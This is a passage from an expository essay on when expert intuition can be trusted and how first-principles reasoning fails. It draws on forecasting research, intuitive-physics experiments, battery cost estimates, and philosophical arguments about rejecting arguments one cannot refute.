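Kahneman and Klein think that the occupations on both lists are the normal case, and that most experts are better at some of their tasks than others. They call this fractionated expertise. An auditor may be very good at checking accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than at predicting hail.

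An expert can have both kinds of intuition about the same subject. A financial analyst can estimate what a company's shares should be worth from its earnings and its competitors, but can't reliably predict whether the price will rise. In American football, Larrick and Feiler report, professional teams are good at judging which college players will succeed, but no team is reliably better at it than the others. A scout's experience therefore supports a judgment that a player is talented much more than it supports a hunch that all the other teams have underrated the player.

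People find it hard to notice when they cross such a boundary. The analyst uses the same knowledge of the company for both judgements and gets regular feedback on the easier one, which can make the analyst more confident about both.

### Forecasting political events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the forecasts of political and economic experts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts forecast political events years ahead no better than attentive newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the setting and call the task "simply impossible". They argue that no one could have forecast the twentieth century, since Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been born female.

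This example shows that nobody could have predicted some very important events, but not that all long-term forecasts must fail. The reasoning can also become circular if we call a setting unpredictable because its experts predict it badly, and then distrust the experts because the setting is unpredictable. The experts may have missed cues that somebody else could use.

Later research suggests that this sometimes happens. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Most questions had answers within about a year, and the volunteers were scored on accuracy. Each year, the researchers picked the most accurate 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters. As a group, they stayed well ahead in later years, which luck alone could not explain. Many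 were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

The tournament shows that political events a few months away are partly predictable. It is weaker evidence about intuition, because superforecasters typically broke questions into parts, looked up how often similar events had happened and revised their estimates many times.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range politics therefore contains some valid cues. But someone who has to wait 25 years for each result can't learn those cues the way a chess player learns patterns, so the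 specialists' advantage probably came mostly from other sources, such as knowledge of weapons programmes.

### Are there really two kinds?

Kahneman and Klein follow Simon in treating both skilled intuitions and creative ideas as recognition. Their example is a remote associates problem with the words "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone can see it is right. They think the people who find it are better at searching for associations that most people have in memory.

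Simon's proposal explains why skill requires practice and why it doesn't carry over from one subject to another. It explains bad intuitions less well, since someone who predicts Julie's grades from her early reading isn't recognising anything about her grades. It also doesn't easily explain discoveries such as Poincaré's. Ralli (2025) objects in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* that creative discovery is more likely to begin when someone sees something unfamiliar in what seemed familiar. Jørn Utzon, the architect of the Sydney Opera House, had struggled with the roof's design for years. He was reportedly stacking pieces of a model when he saw that all the curved shapes might come from a single form. He already knew the pieces well, so familiarity alone can't explain why he saw this only then.

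Gigerenzer's rules of thumb explain how people can judge well when they know little, but a few general rules don't explain how a nurse senses an infection, which depends on many specific signs in newborn babies. Gigerenzer has also recently added long experience to his definition of intuition. Ralli notes that Gigerenzer's 2007 definition instead required a judgement to be strong enough to act on. The change may exclude a beginner's quick use of a rule of thumb, even though Gigerenzer's own research explains why it can work.

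Dörfler and Ackermann's distinction between judgement and insight helps to explain creative work, but it is of little use in deciding which intuitions to trust, because a judgement may rest on feedback from a thousand cases or from none. They also limit their theory to people with a high level of expertise, which leaves out many of the intuitions that most need checking. They acknowledge that they built the distinction from earlier literature and concepts and have not tested it empirically.

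Klein now similarly distinguishes intuition, the use of patterns a person has already learned, from insight, the discovery of new ones. His main example of an insight is a police officer who saw the driver of an expensive car drop ash on the upholstery. The officer realised that neither the owner nor a friend borrowing the car would do that, so the driver might be a thief. Ralli thinks both are kinds of intuition.

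The example is hard to place in either of Klein's categories. The officer had probably never seen a thief do this, but knew a lot about how people treat their cars. Experience had tested the belief that owners look after expensive seats, though perhaps not the step from a dirty seat to a stolen car. Cases like this are a reason to treat compiled intuitions and leaps as two ends of a scale. To decide how far to trust an intuition, we need to know which parts of the judgement have been tested against earlier outcomes, but not exactly what happened in the expert's mind.

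### Signs that an intuition comes from learning

**The number of similar cases with known outcomes.** A few successes are weak evidence. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055

If 100 people with no skill each make ten forecasts at even odds, about five of them will get at least eight right. Getting at least 80 right out of 100 by guessing is practically impossible. Bold successes can be especially misleading. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which economists whose extreme predictions had come true did much worse in their later predictions.

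One sign is **how fast and clear the expert's feedback is**, and whether it also covers the options the expert rejected. The experiments with missing customers support this sign directly, because people learned the wrong level of demand from feedback that was quick but incomplete. The evidence from weather forecasters and experienced bridge players is less direct. They get good feedback and judge their own chances well, but they differ from political commentators in ways other than feedback.

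**Whether the judgement changes with the right details.** *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* reports a controlled experiment in which experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information than novices. Their judgements were also more accurate and closer to one another. One way to check for this sign is to change a detail that should matter, then one that shouldn't, and see which change affects the expert's answer. The German car dealers failed the second part of such a test, because a number someone suggested changed their valuations. Baseball scouts did badly on both parts, since they often missed important facts about players and gave too much weight to the players' looks.

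Whole cases are a better test of experts than lists of features. In another study that Larrick and Feiler describe, physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from accurate lists of what the photographs showed, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but dermatologists and family doctors did worse, apparently because the list interrupted their usual way of looking.

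**One test is whether the judgement stays right when the case is altered.** A rule of thumb can look like understanding until someone chooses a case where it fails. *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* (Proffitt and Kaiser, 1991) describes experiments in which people watched simulated collisions between two balls and judged which was heavier. People used one of two rules: the ball that moves faster after the collision is lighter, or the ball that bounces back is lighter. Both rules often work, but when they disagreed, people did no better than chance.

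University students had a similar problem with floating objects. They were nearly perfect at questions such as which of two floating objects displaces more water. Then the researchers asked what happens to the water level in a fish tank when someone takes a heavy bolt out of a floating toy boat and drops it in the water. Most students said the level stays the same, but it falls. In the boat, an 80-gram steel bolt displaces 80 millilitres of water, enough to support its weight. At the bottom of the tank, it displaces only its own volume, about 10 millilitres.

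These experiments support using altered cases to expose a rule of thumb, although most participants were not experts. Researchers tested the signs separately, so we don't know how well they work together. It also matters how far an altered case is from the expert's normal work, because a chess master who fails on a random position may still have excellent intuitions about real games.

### A veteran in a changed environment

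When conditions change, an expert's compiled intuition can become a leap without feeling any different. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat protection. The firefighters may have decades of experience of how long buildings stand, but none with this kind of damage.

Experience helps if the expert can see that something is wrong. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to notice an unusual situation part of real expertise, and some physicians are good at sensing that a patient doesn't fit any familiar diagnosis. But the firefighters may not be able to see the damage. Experience can also make people less attentive. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which consumers who knew a lot about allergy medicines learned less about a new one than consumers who knew little. When something signalled that the medicine was new, the knowledgeable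 consumers paid closer attention and learned more than the others.

It therefore helps to tell a veteran exactly what has changed before asking for a judgement, and to count only the cases that are still relevant after the change. A lending officer with thirty years of experience who has worked for six months under new bankruptcy laws still knows a great deal about borrowers. But the officer may have only six months of evidence about how borrowers behave under the new laws, and most loans made in that period won't have had time to fail.

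### A physicist and a wheel

Physicists' intuitions about a simple wheel can be poor, even though physics is a very regular subject and physicists are on Shanteau's list of successful experts. *Understanding wheel dynamics* (Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan, 1990) reports five experiments that showed this. In one task, people saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would roll down a ramp faster. The wheels differed in size, weight or how their mass was distributed. For example, one might be a solid disc and the other only a rim. Of the three, only the distribution of mass affects the speed, but most people thought it made no difference. A solid disc accelerates a third faster than a thin rim, whatever their sizes and weights, because less of its energy goes into spinning.

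Bicycle racers and 20 high-school physics teachers made much the same mistakes as undergraduates. The teachers could solve the problems when they had time and paper. In less formal tests, Proffitt and Kaiser found that university physics professors also answered much like beginners when they had to respond quickly without writing equations.

*When physical intuition fails* (2016) describes interviews with 20 physics professors about a related problem. Someone spins a wheel in the air and lowers it onto a floor, where it skids before it starts to roll. Does it end up rolling faster if the floor is rougher? None of the professors had an intuition that led them to the answer. *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I* (2016) adds that 17 of the 20 focused almost entirely on either the force of friction or the time the wheel takes to start rolling.

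Both matter, and they cancel out. Suppose that the wheel is a thin rim whose edge is moving at 4 metres per second when it touches the floor. Friction pushes the wheel forward and slows its spin at the same rate. If v is the wheel's forward speed, a is the acceleration that friction causes and t is the time since it touched the floor, then:

v = at

speed of the edge = 4 − at

The wheel stops skidding when these are equal, so at = 2 and the final speed is 2 metres per second. On a floor where a is 2 metres per second squared, this takes one second. On a floor twice as rough, it takes half a second, but the final speed is still 2 metres per second.

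The conditions for skilled intuition can explain these failures if we apply them to the task rather than the profession. Physicists get plenty of feedback on their equations but little on quick guesses about wheels. Racers spend thousands of hours with wheels, but their sport doesn't require them to predict whether a disc or a rim will roll down a ramp faster. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* suggests that many errors about moving objects come from applying everyday experience too widely, which would make these intuitions leaps from familiar cases.

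Proffitt and Kaiser have a different explanation. They think people can judge a motion by sight only when a single property of the object matters, such as the position of its centre, and that training doesn't change this. If they are right, more feedback wouldn't help much. Someone could test this by asking physicists hundreds of quick questions about wheels and telling them the answer after each one.

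The mathematician and educator Seymour Papert was more optimistic about a similar case. *What does it mean to "make sense" of physics?* (2020) quotes his account of a student who knows that a spinning gyroscope will stay upright but still feels it should fall. Papert thought the student should find out why the intuition is wrong and "debug it" instead of relying only on equations. Until a physicist has debugged their intuition about wheels, the calculation deserves much more trust than their first impression.

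### A snap reaction and a considered sense

"Trust your gut" can mean two different things. One is to trust a first impression, such as distrust of a stranger within seconds of meeting. The other is to trust the sense of what to do that remains after someone has studied a question for weeks, argued about it and slept on it.

Ralli describes both kinds of intuition in the work of judges. US Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy said in 2005 that judges make quick judgements about cases, as everyone does about people. He saw nothing wrong with this as long as the judge then put the reasons into words, checked them and started again if they failed. In 1929, the American judge Joseph Hutcheson described a slower process for difficult cases. He read all the material on both sides, thought about it for a long time and waited for a "hunch" about the right decision.

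Hutcheson's hunch takes in more of the evidence than a first impression does, and it depends less on his mood that morning or on whichever lawyer spoke last. Some of his earlier reasoning was explicit, so he may be able to recover it. If a considered sense changes when the person understands a new argument, that is a good sign that it responds to relevant details.

Studying a case for a long time isn't the same as learning from outcomes. If a higher court overturns a decision, the judge finds out what other judges think, but often not who was telling the truth. A judge who has spent weeks on a case may also have built a very coherent story from poor evidence, which would make the judge more confident but no more accurate. A grandmaster's move after ten seconds is likely to be better than a beginner's after a week, because the grandmaster has learned from many similar positions.

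For a snap reaction, the most useful questions are how many similar cases the expert has seen and what happened in them. For a considered sense, we can also ask what the expert read, which arguments changed their mind and whether they missed anything important. Someone who has thought for a month about a policy that no country has tried may have a better-informed opinion than they did on the first day, but nobody has been able to correct that opinion by seeing how the policy turned out.

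Ralli argues that a good intuition shows where to work next and need not supply the final answer. A judge who senses that a witness's story is wrong can search the transcript for the place where the story stops making sense. This is good advice when there is time to investigate, but a fire commander may have to order the crew out before finding out what is wrong.

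## First-principles reasoning and the ways it fails

When an expert has no track record to justify trusting an intuition, the alternative is to work the answer out from first principles. But this reasoning can also be wrong, and people can feel as sure of a bad argument as Kahneman felt about his assessments of officer candidates.

The basic premises of first-principles reasoning do not depend on how similar cases turned out. Suppose a car maker in 2012 wants to know how cheap batteries could become. An executive reasoning by analogy expects them to stay expensive because they always have been and every rival pays about the same. An analyst using statistics on past cases plots prices against the number of batteries produced and extends the line. An engineer reasoning from first principles lists what a battery contains, finds out what each ingredient costs and adds these up.

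Explicit or slow reasoning is not necessarily first-principles reasoning. The analyst's reasoning is as explicit as the engineer's, but it relies on the future resembling the past. The executive could spend a year comparing rivals' prices without asking what a battery contains. First-principles reasoning can also be fast. A physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine in seconds because it would create energy from nothing, and someone who has practised a chain of deductions, as Descartes recommended, may get through it very quickly.

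What counts as a first principle depends on where the reasoner stops deriving premises. An engineer might take the price of nickel as given, while a mining economist would derive it from the cost of running mines and the demand for steel. A premise that is basic to an argument can therefore still be uncertain or change over time.

### What a battery has to cost

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave a well-known example in an interview with the investor Kevin Rose. According to the extract in goodwine's *Some Interesting Links* (2013), Musk said people assumed that battery packs would stay expensive because they had historically cost $600 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy stored. At that price, the 60 kWh pack of a typical electric car would cost $36,000. Musk instead asked what the materials would cost on the London Metal Exchange. The calculation has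 this form:

materials cost per kWh = sum of (kilograms needed per kWh × price per kilogram)

For example, if a battery needs 0.8 kilograms of nickel per kWh and nickel costs $20 a kilogram, the nickel adds $16 per kWh. Musk listed carbon, nickel, aluminium, polymers and a steel can, and put the total at $80 per kWh, or $4,800 for the whole car's battery. The remaining task was to think of "clever ways" to turn the materials into a cell.

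The research firm BloombergNEF surveys battery prices every year. *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari) and *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (Joule Post, 2026) report its latest averages. The lowest price in this table comes from *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025).

| Price or estimate | US$ per kWh |
|---|---|
| Historical price, according to Musk | 600 |
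| Musk's estimate for materials | 80 |
| Average pack, 2026 | 117 |
| Average electric-car pack, 2026 | 104 |
| Average pack in China, 2026 | 88 |
| Lowest pack price observed, 2025 | 50 |

Musk was right that batteries could become far cheaper, and anyone who expected them to stay near $600 was badly wrong. But at least one seller has sold packs for $50, well below the $80 that the materials supposedly cost. The gap is bigger after inflation, since US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent, making $80 then worth about $112 now.

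The calculation gives a minimum only for a particular design at particular prices. The $50 packs used lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a chemistry that needs no nickel or cobalt. Engineers can also get more energy out of the same materials. If a cell has $80 of materials per kWh and they make it store 25 per cent more energy, the materials cost falls to 80 / 1.25 = $64 per kWh. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* attributes about 38 per cent of the fall in cell costs between the late 1990s and early 2010s to efforts to make cells hold more charge.

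Material prices also change. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as it did a year earlier.

Even a correct minimum doesn't predict the price, because it leaves out everything that keeps prices above it. A pack costs $145 per kWh in North America and $88 in China, a difference that Joule Post attributes to tariffs, taxes and the cost of building supply chains at home. Nobody could have worked out this difference from a list of metals, or how many years it would take to find the clever ways. Predictions based on statistics from past cases can also be wrong. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) predicted another fall in 2026, but prices rose by 5 per cent.

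A minimum can still show that a forecast is impossible. In *Learning only buys you so much*, Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019) studied forecasts based on learning curves, which assume that the price falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, with no lower limit. When they put their own figures for future production into two published models, the models predicted pack prices of $33 and $46 per kWh in 2030, less than the researchers expected the materials to cost. They therefore applied the curve only to the part of the price above the materials cost, and predicted about $124 per kWh by 2030, in 2017 dollars, for nickel-manganese-cobalt (NMC) batteries.

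This more careful forecast was too high. BloombergNEF puts the average price of NMC packs in 2025 at $128, which is a little under $100 in 2017 dollars. Hsieh and colleagues were right that learning curves ignore the cost of materials, but they assumed that cobalt would keep getting more expensive, and according to *Batteries and Learning Curves*, the feared high metal prices did not materialise. Car makers also switched to LFP, the kind of change Hsieh and colleagues had recommended.

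Musk applied the same method to rockets. In *Entrepreneur Elon Musk Talks About his Background in Physics*, an interview with Alaina Levine, he said that a rocket's raw materials cost a few per cent of its price, so "there must be something wrong here". This doesn't follow without another premise. The raw silicon in a computer chip also costs very little compared with the chip, because most of the expense is in manufacturing. A large gap between price and material cost shows where there may be room to save money, but an engineer still has to find out whether there is.

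Musk told Levine that nobody could reason from first principles all the time, because it takes too much mental energy. He said people mostly have to reason by analogy, which he called "essentially copying other people with minor variations". He also said that some of his own solutions come to him in the shower. Even an enthusiast for first principles seems to rely on insight to decide what to derive.

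### Where the premises come from

Musk could look up the price of nickel, but some premises cannot be derived from anything more basic. Aristotle addressed this problem in *Posterior Analytics* in the fourth century BC. He held that scientific knowledge comes from demonstration, which is proof from premises already known. If every premise needed a proof, the proofs would go on forever or run in a circle. He concluded that "demonstration cannot be the originative source of demonstration" and that people must know the first premises in another way.

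He called this other kind of knowledge *nous*, which some translators render as "intuition". People are not born with it. According to the summary of the last chapter in Bouchier's translation of *Posterior Analytics*, repeated perceptions produce memory, many memories produce experience, and from experience the mind grasps something general. For example, someone who has seen many people with the same illness recover after taking a herb may come to see that the herb cures it.

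Scholars disagree about the role of *nous*. Aydede, in *Aristotle on Episteme and Nous*, describes the traditional reading, on which it is a faculty that grasps first principles as true once and for all. This would answer a sceptic, but only by assuming that the faculty doesn't make mistakes. Jonathan Barnes, who translated the *Posterior Analytics*, took *nous* to be the state of understanding a principle, not the method of reaching it. On his reading, we reach principles by induction, or generalising from cases, and the mind has no special power of seeing truths.

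If Barnes is right, people learn Aristotle's first principles from many cases. The principles would then resemble compiled intuitions and be open to the same doubts. For example, Aristotle accepted the principle that heavier objects fall faster, which came from long experience, mostly of stones and leaves.

An argument that checks an intuition rests in the end on another intuition. One reply is that a premise doesn't have to be obvious, because people can test it by its consequences. Few people find it obvious that a moving object keeps moving unless something acts on it, since a cart stops when the horse does. Physicists accept the principle because, along with Newton's other laws, it predicts the paths of planets and cannonballs.

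This reply works well when predictions are easy to check, but a failed prediction doesn't show which premise was wrong. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some of them looked for another planet. There wasn't one, and the fault was in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein replaced.

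The other main reply is to give up the search for a foundation. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that people justify rules of reasoning by comparing them with particular inferences they accept. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls applied this to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium.

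When a person's general principle conflicts with their judgment about a particular case, the method requires them to remove the conflict but doesn't specify which side to change. For example, someone may believe that people should always keep their promises, but also that a driver should miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. Most people would make an exception to the rule. Someone else may believe that the law should treat adults equally but feel that women shouldn't vote. That person should keep the principle and give up the feeling.

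Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can reach reflective equilibrium while holding a mistaken rule. Many gamblers believe that a run of red makes black more likely on the next spin, and might still accept this as a general rule on reflection. Their rule and their bets would then agree, but the rule would still be false. Rawls tried to exclude some unreliable starting points, such as judgements people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. This doesn't exclude the gamblers' belief, because they are calm and would benefit from learning the truth.

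The two replies work best together. Reflective equilibrium makes a set of beliefs consistent, and checking them against outcomes tests whether they are accurate. In ethics and in questions about the distant future, there may be few or no outcomes to check against, so first-principles arguments have less of an advantage over intuition than they do in physics.

### A wrong step, a missing premise and a wrong model

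A long argument can fail even if each step is very likely to be right. Suppose that an argument has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and that mistakes in different steps are unrelated. The chance that all ten are correct is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole argument to have a 90 per cent chance of being free of mistakes, each step needs about a 99 per cent chance of being right. If a step is wrong, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it.

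Steps in real arguments go wrong quite often. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) collected evidence of this to judge how far to trust calculations of very small risks. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

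Somebody who repeats the calculation independently will catch many mistakes like these, but a premise that nobody has thought of is much harder to catch. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how fast rock conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. The real figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues explain that Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Philip England and other geologists argued in 2007 that it mattered more that Kelvin had left out the movement of hot rock deep in the Earth, which carries heat towards the surface. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry had suggested this in 1895.

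Kelvin's argument also conflicted with expert judgement. Many geologists resisted his shorter estimates because the rocks they studied seemed to have taken longer to form. They were right that the physics contained a mistake, though they couldn't find it.

First-principles reasoning can fail because of a wrong model, when people apply a correct general theory to a simplified picture that leaves out something important. American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 to have a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the theory, but their model of the bomb neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. These were some of the world's best physicists and they knew how much was at stake, so talent and care don't guarantee that a model is right.

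A flaw in an argument doesn't always change its conclusion. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated the chance that it would destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years and that the Moon and stars were still there. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived would be around to ask the question. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

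### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, they use this formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the event or claim, and A is the event that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability of X if the argument is unsound.

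Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is only a one in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The case where the report is sound adds about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

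They admit that nobody knows what to put for P(X|not A) in a case like this. For ordinary disagreements, an expert's intuition can sometimes supply the number. Suppose an argument supports a claim at 95 per cent, and a reader thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the argument is sound. The expert's intuition alone gives the claim 10 per cent, which the reader uses in case the argument fails:

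0.95 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.78

If the reader thinks the argument has only a 0.6 chance of being sound, the result is:

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.61

In both cases, the reader should think that the claim is probably true but be much less sure of it than the argument suggests.

This calculation uses the expert's intuition only if the argument fails. It assumes that the expert's doubt has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, or on whether the claim is true if the argument is sound. That is reasonable if the argument already accounts for everything the expert knows. But if the expert has noticed something the argument leaves out, the doubt is a reason to suspect the argument, as it was when geologists doubted Kelvin.

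The size of this effect depends on how well the expert's doubts separate false claims from true ones. Imagine 1,000 claims, each with an argument like this one. The argument is sound for 800 of them, and 760 of these are true. For the other 200, suppose that half are true. Now suppose the expert doubts 90 per cent of false claims and 10 per cent of true ones, whether or not the argument is sound. The expert will doubt 76 true and 36 false claims with sound arguments, and 10 true and 90 false claims with unsound ones. That makes 212 doubted claims, of which 86 are true, or 41 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for two less discerning experts:

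| Doubts false claims | Doubts true claims | Argument is sound | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 41% |
| 60% | 30% | 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 86% |

The last two columns give the probabilities after the expert has expressed doubt. A good expert's doubt makes the claim more likely false than true, even though the argument looked strong. The third expert doubts true and false claims equally often, so their doubt should not change the probability that the claim is true.

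An expert's intuitive doubt is a legitimate reason to think an argument less likely to be sound if the expert's past doubts have tended to be right and the intuition does not rest on the argument's own premises. Disliking the conclusion is not enough. The same doubt should lower the estimate of soundness only once. Someone who lowers it again each time the doubt returns will end up rejecting the argument without having learned anything new.

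A second argument can make up for doubts about the first. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 per cent. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists made three arguments about the black holes it might create, each covering the case where the earlier ones fail. The first was that any black holes would evaporate, the second was that stable ones would probably stay electrically charged, and the third was that if dangerous neutral ones could exist, cosmic rays would have made them too and they would already have destroyed certain stars.

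### Rejecting an argument without finding the mistake

The English philosopher G. E. Moore defended a way of rejecting arguments that doesn't require finding the flaw. David Hume's principles about knowledge seemed to imply that nobody can know that a material object exists. Moore replied in lectures in 1910–11 that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, so at least one of the principles had to be false. The two arguments look like this:

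1. **The sceptic:** If Hume's principles are true, Moore does not know that the pencil exists. They are true. So he does not know it.
2. **Moore:** If Hume's principles are true, Moore does not know that the pencil exists. He does know it. So they are not all true.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They share a first premise, and validity doesn't settle which second premise to believe. Moore thought he was more certain of the pencil than of any philosophical principle. If a valid argument has three independent premises, each 90 per cent likely, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three are true. Someone with good reason to be 99 per cent sure that the conclusion is false should think that at least one premise is wrong, even without knowing which.

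Moore's reversal is sometimes clearly right. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on. People had seen fast runners overtake slow ones, so they were right to reject his conclusion long before mathematicians could explain precisely how infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one.

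The same reversal can also lead people to keep a mistaken belief. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. When Marilyn vos Savant wrote in a magazine in 1990 that the contestant should switch, many readers with doctorates wrote in to say she was wrong. She was right because the first choice is wrong two times out of three, and switching then always wins. The letter-writers were sure that two closed doors meant equal chances. Everyone who rejected Zeno's conclusion had watched races, but the letter-writers had probably never kept count of the results of such games.

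In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2013) gave a different defense of rejecting arguments. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, and Alexander came to think that people are often better off without it. He had read books that rewrote ancient history and found them convincing, then found the replies convincing too, and so on through several rounds. Since he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, he decided to stay with the view of most historians.

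This reasoning depends on how much more often someone is convinced by arguments for true claims than by arguments for false ones. Suppose a layperson is convinced by 90 per cent of arguments for true claims and 80 per cent of arguments for false ones. If they initially give a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, a convincing argument should raise that only to about 11 per cent. For a specialist who is convinced by 90 per cent of arguments for true claims but only 10 per cent of those for false ones, it should rise to 50 per cent. An argument can therefore be much stronger evidence for the specialist than for the layperson, even if neither can find anything wrong with it.

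The obvious objection to letting people reject an argument because its conclusion seems absurd, even when they can't find a flaw in it, is that this protects prejudice. An opponent of women's suffrage in 1900 could have failed to answer any of the arguments for it and still dismissed the conclusion as plainly absurd. A slave owner could have done the same with arguments for abolition. People who can reject arguments this way never have to change their minds, and they will probably do it most when an argument threatens something they want to keep.

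The objection is right about these cases, but people who accept every argument they can't fault will believe whoever argues best, and may do something terrible because they missed a mistake in one step. It would be better to make people justify rejecting an argument they can't fault. The opponent of suffrage could not have pointed to a record of correct judgements about what happens when women vote, and had an interest in the answer. There was also evidence to look at, because New Zealand had allowed women to vote in national elections since 1893. Alexander's deference to historians is easier to defend, because historians have studied the documents and he had nothing to gain.

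Someone who rejects an argument they can't fault should keep looking for the flaw and say what would change their mind. They can hold back from a drastic or irreversible action without declaring the argument's conclusion false. If capable people search for years and find no flaw, the argument deserves more belief than it did at first.

Suppose a grandmaster sees a sequence of six moves that seems to win and can't find a defence for the opponent, but feels that it won't work. That feeling is a compiled intuition, and if the type of position is familiar, the grandmaster may be right to play something else when time is short. With more time, the feeling is a reason to look again for the opponent's best reply. The intuition should count for less as the argument gets shorter and easier to check. If the sequence is a forced checkmate in two moves, the grandmaster should play it even if it feels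 wrong.

A heuristic leap gives much less reason to reject an argument. A battery buyer who had negotiated prices for twenty years might have felt sure in 2012 that packs would never cost less than $200. The buyer had good evidence about what suppliers were charging but none about what a new chemistry would make possible. The feeling was a reason to recheck the engineer's figures, but if they held up, it was no reason to disbelieve them. If the buyer instead had a sudden insight that the engineer had left out the cost of the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside a cell, the buyer would still have no track record that deserved trust, but the engineer could check whether the electrolyte was on the list.

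## Can explicit reasoning check stored experience?

Suppose an accountant glances at a company's figures and says that its cash will run out in about five months. There are three ways to check this intuition. The accountant can rework the steps they once used to reach such answers, dividing the company's £600,000 by the £120,000 it loses each month. A colleague can work out the answer independently from the company's bills and expected income. Or an employer can compare the accountant's last fifty estimates with what happened.

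Experts can retrace the reasoning behind an intuition only if that reasoning was once explicit. Someone who has practised alphabet sums can go back to counting, and the experienced mathematicians Tao describes can turn a quick informal argument back into a proof. But a chess player who has absorbed patterns from thousands of games has no earlier steps to go back to.

First-principles reasoning can check an expert's answer regardless of how the expert reached it, but only if there is a theory strong enough to derive the answer. Engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, whatever a builder's experience suggests, but nobody can work out from physiology alone which newborn is about to develop an infection. Comparing judgements with outcomes, or with a formula's predictions, requires good records but no theory, so it is often the only way to check knowledge that was never explicit.

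A fresh derivation is the only one of these checks that is first-principles reasoning. A track record is evidence from past cases, and retracing the original steps may lead back to a precedent instead of a basic premise. The checks also catch different mistakes. Retracing catches slips of memory, but an expert who believed a wrong step the first time will probably believe it again. A fresh derivation can expose the wrong step if it doesn't reuse it. A track record can show that something is wrong but can't identify the mistake.

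Medical tests are a good example of what a derivation can add to experience. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who take a test have the disease, that the test detects 90 per cent of cases, and that it wrongly gives a positive result to 9 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is therefore:

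9 / (9 + 89) ≈ 0.09

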